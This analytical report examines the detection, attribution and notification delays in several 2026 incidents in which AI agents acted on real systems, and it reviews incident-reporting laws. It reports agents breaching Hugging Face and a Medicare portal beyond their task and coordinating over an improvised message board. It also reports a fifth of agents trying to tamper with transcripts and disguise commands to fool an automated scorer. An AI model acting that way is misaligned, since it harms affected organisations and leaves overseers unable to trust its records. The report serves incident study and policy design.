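The inquiry provides good evidence about what the agents did, but little about the delays. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. This scope excluded the first sighting in May, the alert and matching credentials in July, and OpenAI's investigation process. The account of who at OpenAI noticed what and when therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's report, although Hugging Face's records support the dates of the intrusion and the credential match.

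The investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. By 23 July the company had shut down the work it knew to involve that family of models and locked away the weights. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing the agents' explanations through repeated reruns, as Anthropic did with its own models. They could read an agent's stated reason for joining the attack, but they could not change one detail and rerun the agent to see whether it would join again.

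The investigators also had too much to read themselves. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, for all of them. The investigators instead used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

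Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts was a problem because it was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR reports that the reading agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have noticed it. They also say that the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI.

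Their understanding changed as they got more time and data. On the first visit, they had transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, they had a broader set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for contact with the message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent and not a stage in a project. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have misunderstood much of what happened.

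Concealment by the agents probably did not cause the delay in this case. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some succeeded in disguising commands. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human staff, and the successful attempts were small and obvious tests. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents had tried to mislead human reviewers. The investigators could not, however, rule out subtler tampering that they had missed.

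### The Medicare portal, hour by hour

Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November date the Medicare incident more precisely than earlier sources did. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which puts these dates in order, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then got into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June.

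| Stage | Period (Australian eastern time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recognises the incident | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia | To 2.42 a.m. on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia reads the email | To 2.12 p.m. on 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Its security team confirms the flaw | To 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 9 days after the email | About 4 days |
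| The government tells the public | 24 September | About 5 days |

The gap between the intrusion and the email was 83 days in either country's time. The usual total of 84, which EconoTimes' dates also give, counts from the American date of the intrusion (18 June) to the Australian date of the email (10 September). OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August Canberra time, which was still 11 August in California for most of the day. This was a few days before the "mid-August" of earlier accounts, so the detection delay was a little shorter than the earlier estimate of 58 days and the notification delay a little longer than 26.

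OpenAI found the case while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Hugging Face breach probably prompted that review. If it did, nobody was looking for such cases during the first month, and OpenAI found this one within about three weeks of starting to look. That timing fits the organisational view, but the number of runs also makes such cases harder to find, because a monitor raises more false alarms as it checks more runs.

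OpenAI had already found the incident when the next 29 days began, so the scale of the search can't explain that part of the delay. The company later said it wanted to finish investigating before fully briefing the agencies. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day it saw the connection and went public a day later. One difference is that Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and had disclosed it publicly, while Services Australia didn't know about its own incident and so was not asking questions. Services Australia was still unaware when OpenAI published its long technical report on the Hugging Face breach in the second half of August.

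Australian procedures then added some delay. OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems, which staff checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability", and for several days the agency treated it as one, with its security chief telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The email also said that an AI agent had already used the weakness to read internal files, which deserves a faster response than a weakness alone usually does, but the agency seems to have based its first steps on the term "security vulnerability".

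Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised within days and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). The dates mostly support Albanese. His office learned of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. About 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email, and the government was responsible for the other nine.

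### The German wiki and the Philadelphia police tip

In the German case, agents filled a wiki with posts, and outside researchers reconstructed what had happened. Such researchers start from different evidence than OpenAI had. Wiki software normally records the time and account of every edit, so outsiders can often date the first post exactly and read everything the agents published. But an edit history doesn't contain the agents' instructions or reasoning, or identify the model or the person running it. Someone with only the wiki can measure how long the posts went unnoticed, but will usually need the operator or developer to confirm the attribution.

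In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. This came to light on 9 October, when Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. Because the tip was marked as spam, it probably did little harm, but the police also had no particular reason to ask where it came from. The best remaining chance of detecting the incident was in Anthropic's records.

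The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The two months include both the detection and notification delays, so it is unclear whether Anthropic needed better monitoring or faster reporting. The time from the tip to Anthropic's public report was between 70 and 100 days, depending on the exact date in July.

### Which causes fit which delays

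Companies and governments have given dates for three of the four incidents. The times to attribution and notification are both measured from when the named party recognised the incident.

| Incident | Detection | Attribution to a system | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, from Hugging Face's side | About 2.5 days | 7 days | 3 days to the public |
| Hugging Face breach, from OpenAI's side | 9 days | Same day | Same day to Hugging Face, 1 day to the public |
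| Medicare portal, from OpenAI's side | Up to 54 days | Almost immediate | At least 29 days |
| Police tip, from Anthropic's side | About 2 months, including notification | Probably almost immediate | Included in the 2 months |

The developers attributed the incidents almost immediately because they were reading records of their own models. The victim of the Hugging Face breach did not have those records and took a week. The next table gives the most likely cause of the delay at each stage, which is either one of the three properties of AI discussed earlier or an organisational failure.

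| Stage of delay | Most likely cause | Reasons | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: warnings from 26 May to 11 July | Organisational failure | Staff saw signs in May, June and July, but leaders did not learn of the message board | The behaviour was new, and in a hacking test it may have looked normal |
| Hugging Face: detection by the victim | Organisational failure, if anything | The company later strengthened its alerts for every day of the week | Two and a half days is quick by security standards |
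| Hugging Face: attribution, 13 to 20 July | Organisational failure | Each company had traces of the other and no routine way to compare them | OpenAI recovered part of its evidence only after 19 July |
| Hugging Face: explaining the agents' behaviour, after 20 July | Nondeterminism and model updates, in part | Nobody could rerun the main model to test why its agents joined the attack | OpenAI still has the weights, so the obstacle is access |
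| Medicare: detection | Organisational failure | OpenAI had the record and found the case when it searched | Among billions of runs, even an excellent monitor gives many false alarms |
| Medicare: notification | Organisational failure | OpenAI chose to investigate further before writing | It takes time to establish what an agent reached |
| Medicare: the Australian government's nine days | Organisational failure | Staff checked the inbox once a day and treated the email as a routine report | An agency has to verify a stranger's claim |
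| German wiki: attribution from outside | Organisational failure, tentatively | An operator's records could identify the model, but outsiders don't hold them | Some operators may keep no records, or be impossible to find |
| Police tip: detection and notification | Organisational failure | One model sent one tip, and Anthropic later found it | The split between the two delays matters and could change the diagnosis |

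Diffuse causation explains none of these stages. The closest case is the Hugging Face attack, which hundreds of agents carried out in separate runs, so no single transcript contained all of it. But a single transcript could still show that something was wrong, because agents often recognised in their written reasoning that what they were doing was out of scope.

Nondeterminism and model updates mattered mainly after the companies had identified the system responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach by matching credentials, which didn't require reproducing anything. Explaining why the agents behaved as they did is harder, and parts of the explanation may stay unknown for a long time because the main model can't be rerun.

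An update may also have hidden the problem for a few days. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared software on 6 July, the outage ended and the old message board went offline, so the problem could easily have seemed solved. But the rebuild could not undo the effects of earlier training. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the old board. OpenAI found that agents had learned in training to use improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the idea more obvious to them later.

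The feature of AI that best explains the delays is the amount of activity a company can generate without anyone watching, which the usual list leaves out. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents at once in July, and its review covered billions of runs. No employer could have so many human staff working unsupervised. Ordinary supervision cannot keep up, which gives those who blame AI itself a reasonable argument. Those who blame the organisation can answer that the company decides how many agents to start and should not start more than it can monitor.

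OpenAI gives another reason that falls between the two views. According to its report, misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the existing categories of safety and security incidents, and recognising it may require several specialist teams. An alert about unusual network traffic goes to security staff, who may consider such traffic normal during a security test. A researcher who studies how models behave might have been much more alarmed to see agents messaging one another. Although the behaviour came from AI, a company can decide in advance who should see such an alert.

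### How companies found these cases

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Much of what the public knows about such incidents therefore comes from companies that reviewed their own records in the second half of 2026.

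Few of OpenAI's published cases date from August and September. The company tightened its controls after July, so there may have been fewer incidents in those months. But the right truncation described earlier would produce the same pattern, because later incidents had less time to surface. If OpenAI keeps publishing cases, truncation should cause the number from those months to rise, while a real drop in incidents should keep it low.

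The way companies found these cases also makes the delays nearly always look like organisational failures. A search of stored transcripts can find only incidents that left a recognisable trace in them, and the company could in principle have found any such incident earlier by searching earlier. In the Medicare intrusion, for example, one agent acted against one website, and the transcript contained the evidence from the first day.

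Such a review would be much less likely to find small harms spread across many people, such as those from a slight bias in a hiring model. It would also miss incidents involving customers' agents if the provider kept no transcripts, and companies may not publish everything they find. The 2026 cases are strong evidence that poor monitoring and slow escalation can delay the discovery of an agent's actions by weeks or months, but because of these gaps, they can't show how common such causes are among all AI incidents.

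## Whether incident reporting rules can shorten the delay

OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion after recognising it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States are now setting deadlines for reporting such incidents. A deadline directly limits the time between detecting an incident and reporting it. It can shorten the time before detection, which was longer in the Medicare case, only if it leads companies to look harder for incidents.

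### What the rules require

Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions and deadlines in several of these rules. The proposed federal law is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What starts it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Awareness of the incident, or earlier if a causal link is likely | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
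| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved | Voluntary, in use since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery of the incident | In force since January 2026 |
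| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | The developer's recognition of the incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Four kinds of event, three of which need not cause harm | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Proposed |

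In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, got a longer postponement than most other high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Even with the shorter postponement, the provider of a biased hiring model has about another year before Article 73 can apply.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

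The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override part of this state legislation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing their own incident reporting duties on frontier developers, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California's 15-day reporting deadline would shorten to 72 hours, but states could no longer try different reporting rules. In September the bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that even the AI bills that had cleared committee had not reached the House floor by 17 September. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

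### Deadlines that start with awareness

These deadlines all start when the company recognises the incident or later, rather than on the day the incident began. A company that never recognises an incident therefore never has to report it, and a company that reviews its logs once a year gets more time after an incident begins than one that reviews them daily.

The event that starts the reporting period also matters. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The FRONTIER Act's would start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act's standard is harder to avoid, because a regulator could argue that the company's staff had the facts even if nobody concluded that an incident had occurred.

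Under the EU code, the deadline runs from attribution rather than detection, so it starts only when the provider knows that its model was involved. Suppose a patient dies after a hospital's AI system ranks him too low, and the model's provider hears of the death the next day. If the provider then takes two months to connect the death with its model, the code's ten days start only after that.

Article 73 seems stricter, but doubt about the cause of harm can still postpone a report. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link is reasonably likely, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the serious incident. For a death, the limit is ten days, and a suspected link is enough to require a report. The Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. A provider that knew about the harm, but not that its system had caused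 it, could therefore argue that it was not yet aware of a serious incident. Doubt about the cause lasts longest for diffuse harm, where a single deployer might need years of data.

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem by setting two limits. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must report a major computer failure within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, so it can't gain much time by classifying slowly. An AI law could likewise require providers to send a short first report within a few days of learning of a death or serious injury that an AI system might have contributed to, and allow more time for the causal analysis. Article 73 of the EU AI Act already lets providers send an incomplete report first.

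### What a deadline would have saved

Suppose a company recognises an incident 54 days after it begins and tells those affected after 84 days, roughly as in the Medicare case. The latest it could report is 54 days plus the legal deadline after the incident begins.

| Deadline after recognition | Latest day of report | Days saved out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 69 | 15 |
| 5 days | 59 | 25 |
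| 72 hours | 57 | 27 |
| 24 hours | 55 | 29 |
| Immediate report | 54 | 30 |

Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days, but even immediate reporting would leave 54 of the 84 days. Better monitoring could save more. By the earlier log-review formula, a company that reviews its logs every 30 days and catches 90% of incidents each time takes 18 days on average to detect one. With a 15-day deadline, it would report by about day 33, whereas a company that reviews its logs less often would report by day 57 even with a 72-hour deadline.

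These savings also depend on the law covering the event, and the Medicare intrusion probably falls outside California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Nothing known about the Medicare case clearly fits any of them.

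A report under these laws may also never reach the victim. The FRONTIER Act would send it confidentially to a new official at the Commerce Department, who would have to allow access only to people who need the information. OpenAI could have reported the intrusion within 72 hours and still left Services Australia unaware of it. To shorten the delay for victims, a law would also have to require that they be notified, as data breach laws often do.

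The FRONTIER Act could have made more difference before the Hugging Face breach. It would require a report of any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even one that caused no harm, but it doesn't define the term. If the term covers agents that reach the internet against the rules, a report would have been due on 29 May, because OpenAI staff had the relevant facts on 26 May. That was 43 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If the deadline ran from the monitoring alert of 27 June instead, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the breach.

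Although a report would not have stopped the tests by itself, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain to the government why its agents were reaching the internet, and might then have told the security leaders who didn't know about the message board. This depends on whether staff recognise strange behaviour during a hacking test as a legal matter, and whether a court treats one team's knowledge as the company's.

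### Events that slip through the criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined which incidents a reporting system would pick up. They designed a procedure for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, based on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. An assessor applies eight criteria in order:

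1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the event outside the system's scope, as military uses might be?
3. Is it on a short list that always calls for escalation, such as help with a biological weapon or theft of a model's weights?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should count as one?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
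7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries involved and the data available from the developer. For the original ten, the criteria led to five escalations, two alerts and three discards. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

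Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause a reporting system to miss incidents. The first is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may discover that someone has stolen its model's weights but have no way to see what the thief does with them. Under the World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this, because theft of weights would count as an incident whether or not it caused harm.

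Reporting rules can also miss serious harm if they assess each incident separately. At the peak of one episode, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might score two or three on the severity scale, but researchers put the harm from millions of them at four or five. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) avoids this problem by requiring banks to combine related failures that share a root cause.

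Some thresholds are also hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether its system has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", one of the EU's four categories. California's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, is much easier to apply, but it would leave out a breach involving 10,000 users that caused psychological harm to some of them. DORA sets lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

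The fourth pattern matters most for diffuse causation. Reporting rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are "standing conditions" that continue at a low level across a large population. The paper cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of risk for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Depending on whether the existence of these cases counts as an incident, they would either trigger reports constantly or never be reported.

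Gomez and colleagues suggest setting tolerances, as banks do for fraud losses. A provider would measure the harm continuously and report when the rate rose abnormally or crossed a set level. By the two-group formula used earlier, detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.077% requires about 2.4 million users in each period. A provider with hundreds of millions of weekly users could do this in a week, but a small one could not. The measured rate could also change because the provider had updated the software that classifies conversations. A trigger based only on change would miss a harm that had occurred at the same rate from the first day, so a tolerance also needs a fixed upper limit.

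The study covers ten incidents, and other assessors might have judged them differently. Both the Grok images and psychological harm from chatbots met the criteria for escalation, yet neither reached level four in any single category under the severity scale's own descriptions. Escalating them therefore required judgement that a busy official might not exercise. Because the study began with known incidents, it shows which ones a rule might fail to escalate, but not how quickly anyone would have noticed them.

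### What breach notification laws suggest

Companies have had to report data breaches for much longer. California's law, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect in 2003. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has generally required companies to tell regulators within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. If such rules make companies look harder for intruders, companies should detect intrusions sooner after the rules take effect.

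Mandiant's earlier reports fit this idea only loosely. Between 2018 and 2019, the median dwell time in its investigations fell from 177 to 54 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and from 78 to 56 days worldwide. The region where GDPR was new improved much more, but it also had much more room to improve, the law covers only part of it, and a change in the mix of attacks could have produced the same fall. IBM's average of 183 days to identify a breach, more than two decades after California's law took effect, suggests that a duty to report doesn't make detection fast.

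In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), the best-known study of these laws, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that American state laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. This is evidence that notification can limit harm, perhaps because people who are warned can protect themselves, but the study did not measure whether companies detect breaches sooner.

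A duty to report could even discourage a company from looking for incidents. Suppose an incident costs a company $5 million if it finds and reports it, and $20 million if an outsider exposes it. If the company doesn't look, its expected cost is $20 million multiplied by the chance of exposure. Ignoring the cost of the search, looking is cheaper only if that chance is above 25%. The chance may be high for an attack on another company, which has its own logs, but it may be close to zero for a hiring model that slightly lowers thousands of scores. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day would not change this calculation much, because a company that hasn't learned the relevant facts isn't late in reporting them.

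Prompt reports can still speed up detection at other companies, as happened after the Hugging Face break-in became public. They help more if they describe how the incident happened, so that others know what to look for.

### Proposals to find incidents sooner

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose that organisations be required to report serious incidents. Organisations could choose to report lesser ones, and members of the public could also report incidents directly. Mandatory reports would mainly shorten the notification delay, while public reports could shorten the detection delay, particularly when a user can see harm that the company's monitors miss.

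The FRONTIER Act would open its confidential reporting channel to the public. The official in charge would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public. Single cases of diffuse harm look ordinary, so public reports work best when an agency combines them and looks for patterns.

Near-miss reporting could reveal a weakness before it causes harm, which could prevent a later incident or make it less surprising. American pilots can confidentially report mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes early. An engineer who sees AI agents sharing a message board could use a similar channel, although AI companies would also need to protect that engineer's job.

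Wei and Heim treat such features as parts of one design with seven choices, including who sends and receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report. The choices affect one another. For example, a regulator that can fine companies is well placed to enforce a deadline, but people may prefer to report near misses to an agency without that power. A single office that tries both to enforce deadlines and to collect near-miss reports may get prompt reports of serious events but very few of minor ones.

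An incident regime for national security would start with a model's capabilities. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Ortega proposes that developers make a case for a system's security before deploying it, and then be required to report incidents to a government agency that would help revise their safeguards. A separate U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill, introduced on 25 June 2026, covers dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. A duty to report capabilities could warn the government before an incident begins, but it would do little about a faulty scoring model, which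 is dangerous because of how people use it.

Outside reviewers could also find incidents that a company has overlooked. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the verifier would report at least every six months. If it looked for incidents only when preparing reports six months apart, it would find them an average of three months after they happened, even if it missed none. Checking how the company monitors its agents from day to day would be more useful.

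### Proposals to explain incidents sooner

Record-keeping duties mainly shorten the time it takes to attribute an incident. Once the EU's postponed rules apply, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will generally have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Logs kept that long would still exist for an incident that someone recognises after 54 days, but not for the diffuse harms that take longest to recognise. As a compromise, providers and deployers could keep a few facts for several years, such as the model version, the score and the outcome, and delete the conversations sooner.

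Article 73 also restricts model updates during a provider's investigation. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This protects the evidence, but a provider may need to change a dangerous system quickly. Saving an exact copy first would preserve the evidence and still allow a quick fix.

For the hardest cases, some researchers want independent investigators with a legal right to evidence. METR's team could study the Hugging Face attack only on OpenAI's terms. Congress gave the agency that investigates American air crashes the power to demand records and testimony, so its investigators don't need an airline's invitation. A similar agency for AI could compare evidence from several companies, which might have sped up attribution in the Hugging Face case. It could save much more time where a company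 refuses to cooperate.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to investigate major computer intrusions, operated without such a law. It could not compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025, partway through an inquiry into Chinese intrusions at telephone companies. The FRONTIER Act gives auditors broad access to a developer's records, but to check safety practices rather than to investigate a particular incident.

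### Objections to mandatory reporting

When companies fear lawsuits, their lawyers may delay a report until every sentence is legally safe. Lawmakers can limit this effect. For example, a 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure prevents courts from using a company's incident report as evidence against it, although plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts in other ways. The FRONTIER Act makes reports confidential but lets state attorneys general opt in to receive them. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, so a developer might write its reports with a future lawsuit in mind. Complete protection also has a drawback, because injured people may need the same evidence. In Europe, a defendant that withholds evidence may face a presumption that its product was defective.

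Another objection is that officials will receive more reports than they can read. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, prefers voluntary channels for minor events and mandatory reports only for serious ones, which would keep the number of urgent reports manageable. However, events that look minor are often early warnings. When OpenAI staff saw the message board in May 2026, it had done no obvious harm. Voluntary reporting also lets the developer decide whether to report. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers hold most of the information about hazards but have the least incentive to report it, while those who could judge the resulting harm never see the event that led to it.

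A mandatory summary might be a better compromise. Developers could report serious events within days and send a monthly count of minor ones, grouped by type, with a few examples. An official who saw the number of agents bypassing network limits rise from three to 40 could ask for details without reading 43 separate reports.

Reports can also expose private conversations, trade secrets or instructions for an attack. A first report rarely needs any of these. The FRONTIER Act requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, though officials could ask for more. Investigators who need full transcripts could read them at the company under restrictions on copying, as the bill already allows for auditors. But researchers can't measure a delay from one date. If reports gave separate dates for when the incident began, when it was recognized and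 when its cause was identified, researchers could measure how long each stage took, and the dates would reveal no secrets.

Confidentiality also delays when the public learns about incidents. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would give Congress anonymised, combined information about incidents once a year, starting by January 2028. Another developer whose models have the same fault could wait many months for a warning, unless officials passed it on sooner.

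### OpenAI's voluntary targets

In September 2026, OpenAI set its own timetable for telling the public about misbehaving models, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer and have no fixed deadline. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if they think OpenAI should disclose a case but are overruled.

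Twelve business days are 16 to 18 calendar days, close to California's 15, and OpenAI's targets cover many events that the state's definition leaves out. But OpenAI expects the slowest track to include complex cases involving third parties. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were both such cases, so there may be no firm deadline in the cases where outsiders most need a warning. OpenAI can also miss its targets without breaking any law. It may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, which would help if it did so routinely.

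The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed with the new policy happened in October 2025, more than ten months before the disclosure, when a model uploaded files to a public hosting service without asking the user. Fried and Sabin don't report when OpenAI first noticed, so the new targets might have removed anywhere from almost none to nearly all of that delay. The employee channel could matter more than the number of days. The team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026 could have used the channel to alert safety specialists directly, if the team recognised the board as a safety problem.
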